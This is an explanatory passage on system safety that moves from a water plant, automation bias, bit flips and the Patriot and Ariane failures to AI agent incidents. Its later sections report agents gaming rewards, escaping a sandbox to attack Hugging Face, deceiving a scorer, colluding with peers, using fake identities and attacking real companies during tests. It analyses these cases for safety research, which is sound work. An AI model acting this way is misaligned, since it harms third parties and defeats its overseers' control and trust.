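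At the water plant, retraining would do little to prevent the slip, because the operator already knew the dose should be 2.0. It could help with the disagreeing probes, where she lacked knowledge. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, recommends competency measures for mistakes and advises against disciplining people for them. For slips and lapses, it recommends workplace design, independent checks and fewer interruptions.

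A confirmation box on the dosing screen would be a weak redesign, since an operator who sees it 50 times a week will soon press "yes" without reading it, much as the Therac-25 operator pressed the key to proceed. Having the software refuse any dose above a set limit would work better because it does not depend on the operator's attention. It would also stop some mistakes and violations. *Managing human reliability*, from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, likewise ranks measures aimed at the individual low in the order of preference and notes that they do not address every type of error.

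The plant could also remove most of the hazard by using a weaker chlorine solution, so that the pump could not deliver a harmful dose even at full speed. Like a mechanical stop on the pump, this would work whatever had caused the wrong dose. But the plant might then be unable to raise the dose quickly during a contamination scare.

### People supervising AI

Many organisations now rely on a person to catch an AI system's errors, much as Boeing relied on pilots to catch MCAS's errors. At the water plant, for example, an AI model might recommend each dose and an operator might approve it. If the model is nearly always right, the operator will have little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

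In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those given correct advice.

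The training evidently did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. But the comparison group had correct AI advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. It does not show that doctors with faulty AI advice do worse than doctors with none. The cases were also written exercises, and half of them contained a planted error, probably a far higher share than a doctor would meet in practice.

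The design of the checking task also affects how well people catch errors. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, while paying for good performance had no consistent effect. A plant operator who must fill in a form whenever she rejects a recommended dose may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong one.

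Relying on AI may also weaken the skill a supervisor needs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of cases before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or the doctors' workloads could explain some of the fall.

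Figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of the permission requests they saw. The users may have barely read the requests, or about 93 per cent of the requests may have been fine. To tell which, one would need to know how many of the approved actions a careful reviewer would have refused.

The water plant could measure this directly by mixing wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and counting how many the operator catches. Even if she caught all of 20, her miss rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent, by the 3/p rule used for software tests. She would also probably be more alert in a simulator than at three in the morning.

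## How does a correctly built system become dangerous in conditions nobody foresaw?

When algae coats the water plant's chlorine probe, the dosing program adds too much chlorine even though it follows its specification and nobody has made a slip. More careful typing or another code review would not prevent the overdose.

Conditions outside a system can make it dangerous in three ways. They can damage it, as when radiation changes a number in a computer's memory. People can use it in circumstances its designers assumed would not arise. Its sensors and rules can also be inadequate for a situation that was always possible, such as algae growing in warm water.

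### Bit flips

A computer stores numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1. Particles from the Sun and cosmic rays from outside the solar system strike the atmosphere and set off showers of other particles. When one of these particles hits a memory chip, it can release enough electric charge to flip a bit. This usually does no lasting damage to the chip, and the wrong value disappears when the program next writes to that location, so an inspection afterwards may find nothing.

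The consequences depend on which bit flips. Suppose the dosing program stores a dose of 2.0 as 20 tenths, or 00010100 in binary. Flipping the last bit gives 21, a dose of 2.1, which nobody would notice. Flipping the first bit gives 148, a dose of 14.8.

Yampolskiy's environmental route to dangerous AI includes a cosmic ray flipping one bit, which happens routinely in aircraft. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, cites an estimate of around 60 errors an hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm on 11 November 2025. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, put radiation at that peak at almost ten times the normal level. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, an ordinary flight has about six an hour per gigabyte. A flight computer with a thousandth of a gigabyte would then have one error about every 170 hours of ordinary flight.

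Designers therefore add check bits so the hardware can find and correct a single wrong bit, or they keep three copies of a number and use the majority value. Yang (2026) warns in *Risk assessment of muon single-event effects for low-altitude aircraft* that chips become considerably more susceptible to muon-induced errors as their components shrink. For drones and air taxis with a gigabyte of memory, Yang considers redundancy or similar protection necessary regardless of how the chips are manufactured.

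### The Airbus A320 action

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched down without a command from its pilots. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In a notice to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, Airbus traced the weakness to one type of elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that the problem might affect about 6,000 jets.

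EASA, the European aviation regulator, ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November. It allowed an aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order, describes the worst case as an elevator movement that could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength.

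For many aircraft, the remedy for the radiation problem was to go back to the previous software. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, one participant asked how changing software could help against random bit flips. Another suggested that a condition tested in the new code might be more vulnerable to them. For example, a program that stores a yes-or-no decision in one bit and relies on it for several seconds is more exposed than one that recalculates the decision many times a second. This might explain the problem with L104, but the discussion did not establish that it does.

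The evidence that radiation caused the JetBlue incident is weaker than the November announcement implied. Ryden and Dyer, who study radiation at the University of Surrey, found the reference to intense solar radiation puzzling, because levels on 30 October were normal. Dyer later suggested in *Struck by a cosmic ray* that a cosmic ray might have hit the computer. Neither the NTSB's account of January 2026 nor EASA's directive of July 2026 mentions radiation. The NTSB, which was still investigating in January, listed a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor, and EASA cited a malfunction of the ELAC.

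Investigators may never settle the question. Ryden and Dyer compare the incident to a 2008 upset on a Qantas Airbus A330 that injured many people. Australian investigators never established what corrupted the data on that flight, but they found that the flight-control software mishandled it. If a cosmic ray did hit the JetBlue aircraft, its software still matters, since A320s with the older version had been flying through the same background radiation. Removing L104 was reasonable under either explanation, because airlines could do it within days and had no way to eliminate cosmic rays.

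### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the air base there did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

Once the radar had detected a missile, the computer predicted where it would be next and searched only that area. The prediction needed the time in seconds, but the clock counted in tenths of a second, so the program multiplied the count by 0.1. Just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form, 0.1 has no exact binary form. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that the 24-bit version stored in the computer was 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20), too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours,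 or 360,000 seconds, the error was:

360,000 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the search area moved from the target as the computer kept running.

| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

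After about 20 hours, the target was outside the area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Skeel points out that a slow clock should not have mattered, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by the same proportion, nearly all of the error disappears when the program subtracts them. But programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate time conversion in some places and not in others that needed it. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole 0.34-second error remained.

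The Patriot was designed to defend against Soviet aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it guarded fixed sites around the clock. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, and the system loses a Scud at 50 per cent, so the data implied a limit of 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate it. They warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because they presumed nobody would run a battery for that long. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

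Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so an accurate clock might not have saved the soldiers.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units, which measured its position and movement, were practically the same as those on the earlier Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

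1. Code that aligned the guidance units before launch kept running after lift-off, when its results no longer meant anything.
2. Ariane 5 built up much more horizontal speed than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so one number in this code grew far larger than expected.
3. The program tried to convert the number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The conversion failed, and the active guidance unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error.
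4. The flight computer could not switch to the backup unit, which had the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

The alignment code kept running after lift-off because this let Ariane 4 crews restart an interrupted countdown without a delay of 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989, and Ariane 5 did not need it.

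Engineers had looked for conversions that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin made the other three safe, but the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against flight path data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification.

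Tests missed the problem for the same reason. The supplier tested the units thoroughly, but not under the conditions of Ariane 5's flight path, and the simulations of the complete flight used software in place of the units. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure.

The board criticised the Ariane programme for planning only for random hardware failures, which a backup unit can handle. It argued that engineers should assume software is faulty until they have shown that it is correct.

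### Programming errors or changed conditions?

Both disasters required a weakness in the code and conditions that exposed it. The Patriot's time conversion was inaccurate from the start, but a restart every few hours would have kept the error small. Ariane 5's unprotected conversion had caused no trouble on Ariane 4. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) attributes the loss to system engineering rather than poor software engineering. This seems the better description, because the component was reused without being checked against the new rocket's flight path, although the Inquiry Board also criticised the specification, the tests and the reviews.

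How people label a failure affects which remedy they look for. The Army treated the Patriot's clock as a software problem, so the soldiers at Dhahran had to wait for new software to arrive by air and road. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The Army could have used its message of 21 February to tell them to restart it every eight hours.

Under the 3/p rule, a run of successes supports a claim about reliability only for the conditions in which the successes occurred. A hundred more Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the dangerous conversion, because the converted value stayed within its limit on that rocket's flight path.

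The Inquiry Board's remedy was to require a statement of operating limits for every critical device. At the water plant, the statement might be "Clean the probe weekly when the water is above 20 degrees," and someone could then be made responsible for cleaning it. But the plant's engineers can write this instruction only if they have considered that algae might grow on the probe.

### ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Engineers call this "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on them.

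A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on what a component can do. A triggering condition is the feature of a situation that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. At the water plant, the probe cannot tell a coating of algae from a lack of chlorine, and the specification requires no second measurement. Both are functional insufficiencies, and algae growth is the triggering condition.

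The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a driver may read his phone because the car has always stayed in its lane. The standard excludes deliberate abuse that clearly violates the intended use. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the car's attention sensor is harder to classify, because he acts on purpose but manufacturers know that people do this.

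The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Tests show that the plant copes with heavy rain | The plant would cope with a sudden frost, but nobody has checked |
| **Unsafe** | Engineers know that algae can coat the probe | Something else can cause a believable false reading, and nobody has thought of it |

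Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas. In outline, they:

1. Describe what the system should do and where it will operate.
2. Identify behaviour that could hurt people, and decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. Look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them.
4. Improve the sensors or rules, restrict where the system operates, or make misuse harder.
5. Test the known scenarios.
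6. Search for unknown ones, for example with long road trials and randomly varied simulations.
7. Decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, then watch for new scenarios in service and repeat the process.

Finding algae on the probe moves that scenario from unknown to known, and fitting a second kind of sensor may then make it safe. But it is hard to know how many unknown scenarios remain. Suppose a dangerous situation of some kind arises, on average, once in 100,000 miles of driving. If there are ten kinds, each arising once in a million miles, a million miles of testing will reveal about six of them. If there are 1,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 million miles, the same testing will reveal about ten and miss 990. Fixing everything the tests found would remove about 63 per cent of the danger if there were ten kinds, but only 1 per cent if there were 1,000. Philip Koopman,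 an American specialist in vehicle safety, has long warned that driving may have such a "heavy tail" of rare situations.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 3/p rule gives:

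3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

That distance would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

Robotaxis have made this a practical question. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. It estimated that they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury.

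By then at least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo car. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo. Neither account suggests that the Waymo was to blame, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of blame. If the comparison includes both deaths, the distance needed to support Kalra and Paddock's claim rises from 275 million to about 578 million miles.

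The evidence on injuries is stronger because injuries are much more common than deaths, so a real difference shows up sooner. Waymo made the comparison itself, though its researchers have published an earlier version in a peer-reviewed journal and the company releases the underlying crash data. The figures come almost entirely from ordinary streets, since Waymo opened motorway trips to the public only in November 2025. As the Ariane 4 reasoning implies, they are weak evidence about driving at 70 miles an hour or in snow.

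A good average safety record can also hide a dangerous response to one kind of situation. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and sign were not visible from there. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses.

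Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 over illegal passes of school buses, and had already updated their software by then. Its engineers obviously knew about school buses, but their tests had apparently not covered all the ways a car can meet one. None of the passes injured a child, so they did not count in Waymo's injury figures. The Austin district reported more illegal passes after the update, so the scenario was still unsafe even though it was now known.

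## Can a system become dangerous through its own actions?

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because their software handled one situation badly. An AI agent, which is an AI system that uses software tools over many steps to complete a task, can also do harm by pursuing its task effectively. Suppose the water plant tells an agent to keep the pumps running without interruption. The high-dose alarm stops the pumps whenever it rings, so switching it off is an effective way to do the job, and the agent does so. Nobody told it to switch off the alarm or hid an instruction to do so in its code or training data.

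Harm belongs in this class if the system chose the harmful action as a means to its task, or to a goal it acquired in training, and nobody planted or ordered that action. The overdose caused by algae does not qualify, because the dosing program applied one fixed rule to a false reading and had no alternatives. Harm from a backdoored model, or from an agent that a criminal tells to rob a bank, does not qualify either. The closest column in Yampolskiy's table is "independently", although an agent can act this way without changing itself.

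An analyst can test whether an action was a means to something else by removing the benefit and seeing whether the behaviour stops. For example, an agent might switch off an alarm that stops the pumps. If the agent leaves the alarm alone once it no longer stops the pumps, the agent was probably trying to keep the pumps running. If it still switches the alarm off, an ordinary bug or a planted instruction becomes a more likely explanation.

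### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well on a measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose half the town's water goes to streets near the plant and half to streets at the far end of the pipes. Each week the agent chooses where to take 100 water samples, and the plant scores it on the percentage that contain no bacteria.

| What the agent does | Clean water, near streets | Clean water, far streets | Score | Clean water, whole town |
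|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes 50 samples in each area** | 98% | 80% | 89 | 89% |
| **Does the same and flushes the far pipes more often** | 98% | 90% | 94 | 94% |
| **Takes all 100 samples near the plant and stops flushing the far pipes** | 98% | 70% | 98 | 84% |

Moving the samples gives the highest score but the worst water. Every sample result is genuine, so an auditor checking the laboratory records would find nothing wrong. A less capable agent might never think of moving the samples and would flush the pipes instead, so upgrading the agent could make the town's water worse. The plant can fix where samples are taken, but the agent may then find that bacteria counts are lower at certain times of day and sample then.

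Training can reinforce such shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a technical report on an attack by its own agents, with examples from their training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, and found that this kind of cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the attack.

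### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no open route to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best.

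The agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records over six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

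OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would check their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their calculated flags.

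Many agents wrote in their reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. METR's scan found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

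Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Seeking a high score does not explain this behavior. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to improvised channels. METR's remit did not cover training, so nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this explanation.

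METR's own findings also warrant some caution. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had been misleading.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out of a sandbox, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left them with internet access. Anthropic's instructions had stated that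 there was none.

Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on each time. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python Package Index, and the package ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.
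- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. This judgement is reasonable for the internal model, which stopped once it had better information, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued the attack despite having correct information. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, regardless of what it believed about its surroundings.

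### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press a project maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

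AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so isolation did not fail. It had not told them to stay away from real people because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs behaved the same way despite having the instructions they needed.

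Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The share of runs with such actions was about seven times as high for Mythos 5, but the runs were not independent, so this does not show that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to misbehave. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

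### Four causes of the Hugging Face attack

Each of four explanations for the Hugging Face attack has good evidence behind it, and each leaves something out.

| Candidate cause | Evidence | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator error in isolating the agents** | Many test runs shared one package service and one set of login details | Why the agents used the gap to attack another company |
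| **Faulty objective** | Training had rewarded cheating, and no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Why some agents gave up their own chances to help others |
| **Unforeseen setting** | Models trained to cooperate through an official tool met on an improvised message board | Why OpenAI was unprepared, when agents had used such boards since May |
| **The agents' own action** | Nobody planted or ordered the attack, and agents chose it after writing that it was out of scope | Why the agents were able to get out |

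The impossible tasks clearly mattered, since they made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The setting also mattered. When OpenAI later gave its models the instructions and software it uses in its products, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in preliminary tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI also had several chances to prevent the attack. On 26 June, agents took control of the package service, which OpenAI did not discover until 5 July. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In the 2004 vocabulary, this was a bad decision, much like the shift supervisor's decision to silence the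 alarm.

An investigator asked to pick one cause would probably pick the one their own department could fix. A security team would improve the isolation, and a training team would stop rewarding cheating. Better isolation alone might have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had models that look for a way out whenever a task seems impossible. If only the training had improved, the sandbox's security would still have depended on every one of tens of thousands of agents behaving well.

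### Misalignment, mistake or malfunction?

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed four categories of AI risk in 2025. In misuse, a person directs an AI system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, whereas in a mistake it does not know its action will be harmful. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people and systems, with none of them clearly at fault.

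The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote with the backing of about 30 governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category includes both unreliable answers and loss of control over an AI system. The AI Risk Repository, described earlier, sorts risks by entity, intent and timing.

| Case | Google DeepMind | International AI Safety Report | AI Risk Repository |
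|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack on Hugging Face** | Misalignment | Malfunction | AI, intentional |
| **Mythos 5's Python package** | Mistake, if the model really took the internet for a simulation | Malfunction | AI, probably unintentional |
| **Fake identities in AISI's test** | Misalignment or mistake | Malfunction | AI, intent unclear |

Google DeepMind's categories depend on what the system knew, which is often the hardest thing to establish. AISI cannot yet classify its own incident because it does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The term "malfunction" applies regardless of what the system knew, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) uses it for Anthropic's incidents. But the term is broad enough to include minor errors, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong.

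The distinction is worth making where there is enough evidence, because the remedies differ. Telling Mythos 5 that it had internet access might have prevented its attack. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew that they were on the internet and outside the scope of their task, so telling them would have done little.

The repository's question about timing is also awkward to answer, because the attack arose both before and after deployment. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, while the research model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

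### Can an AI system intend harm?

Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack played down any intent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models were only completing a task and may not have considered their work cheating. A Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later findings indicate that the agents knew they were cheating, but do not contradict the claim that they had no wish to damage anything. Someone can knowingly cause harm without wanting it, as when a factory owner dumps waste in a river to save money, knowing that it will kill the fish.

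On a functional view, it is reasonable to say that a system intends something if saying so helps predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. The imaginary scorer is good evidence for it. Someone who knew only how OpenAI really scored the test would have expected the agents to submit their calculated flags and stop. Predicting the attack also required knowing what the agents had concluded about the scorer and what they were trying to achieve.

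The agents also adapted when OpenAI blocked them. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about, but by 8 July agents had found another way to communicate and were reaching the internet again. This resembles the threat shifting that NIST describes in human attackers. An engineer can therefore expect a single repair to protect less against such an agent than against an ordinary bug, without deciding whether the agent has wishes or feelings.

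Sceptics reply that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people explaining their plans, so a model may write text that reads like a plan but did not cause the action that followed. METR's evidence about motives is also tentative, because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the agents' apparent motives and METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. Among 100 agents that had joined the attack at its peak, the model found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive in about 60.

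Another, more practical objection is that a company that blames an attack on its agents' intentions may draw attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards and let the test continue. This is a good reason not to treat an agent's intent as an excuse, but it does not make the agent's behaviour any less goal-directed, since people can be responsible for an attack even if an agent chose the target.

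The functional view needs a limit, because it also allows us to say that a thermostat "wants" a room to be warm. Removing the benefit of deception and seeing what changes would be a stronger test than reading what the agents wrote. Investigators could rerun the tasks, tell the agents clearly that nobody would check the transcripts, and count how many still tried to deceive a scorer. METR could not do this with the main research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers.

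The one natural hint was that an agent that had coordinated much of the early cheating seemed to focus less on Hugging Face after other agents failed to find any connection between the company's servers and the test. But that agent's transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

### Capability thresholds and alignment tests

Developers' safety policies rely heavily on capability thresholds. The developer measures what a model can do and requires stronger safeguards once it passes a certain level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* confirmed this two weeks later.

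A capability threshold is useful because a model that cannot break into a server will not do so, whatever its goals. But developers often measure capability with safeguards switched off, and all three of the summer's incidents happened during such tests. Policies written mainly for product releases can also miss the testing stage. The risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

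Alignment tests try to measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 is a rate of about one in 23,500. If that were the true rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 96 per cent chance of finding no cases. By the 3/p rule, a developer would need about 70,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The average is also misleading, because four of the six runs came from the same scenario. A developer would probably learn more by varying the scenarios than by repeating them.

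A large improvement can also leave a substantial risk when a company runs many agents. Suppose one run in 50 leads to a break-in, and better instructions cut this by a factor of 100, to one in 5,000. A company that launches 30,000 runs should still expect about six break-ins. If the agents share a message board, even one break-in may lead to more, because the successful agent can post its method for the others to use.

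A model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested, which makes alignment tests difficult in a way that tests of a dosing pump are not. In Anthropic's incidents, models mistook real systems for a test. A developer therefore needs to know how a model behaves when it believes the consequences are real, when it believes they are not, and when either belief is wrong.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposals for what to examine after a failure, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would deal with the cause. Both questions were outside the scope of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI has published its own answers.

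### Safety cases

A safety case brings such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models do the same. It argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, so the safety case would also cover testing.

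Some companies had already promised something similar. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to make an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

A safety case for running ExploitGym could have rested on any of three claims: that the agents were unable to do serious harm, that the sandbox would hold them, or that they would not try to get out. OpenAI could hardly have relied on the first, since the test was meant to measure the agents' capabilities. The other two were already in doubt because, in May, agents had tried to get out and some had reached the internet. If the on-call staff on 27 June had been working from a written case, they could have seen that the alert contradicted it, but this would have helped only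 if the case had required the test to stop when one of its claims failed.

Safety cases have failed badly in other industries. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. Nancy Leveson objects more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An AI company under pressure to release a model has the same temptation. One remedy is to pay an outside team to look for flaws in the case and to publish what it finds.

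The evidence in a safety case also needs to come from sources that do not fail together. OpenAI recommends several overlapping and independent controls, and it uses a second AI model to review risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But over 90 per cent of the agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack, often to help agents they called their peers. If the reviewing model has had similar training, it may also tend to help other agents, so a developer should not count it as independent until tests show that it will report another agent.

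## Can faults and attacks go into one risk calculation?

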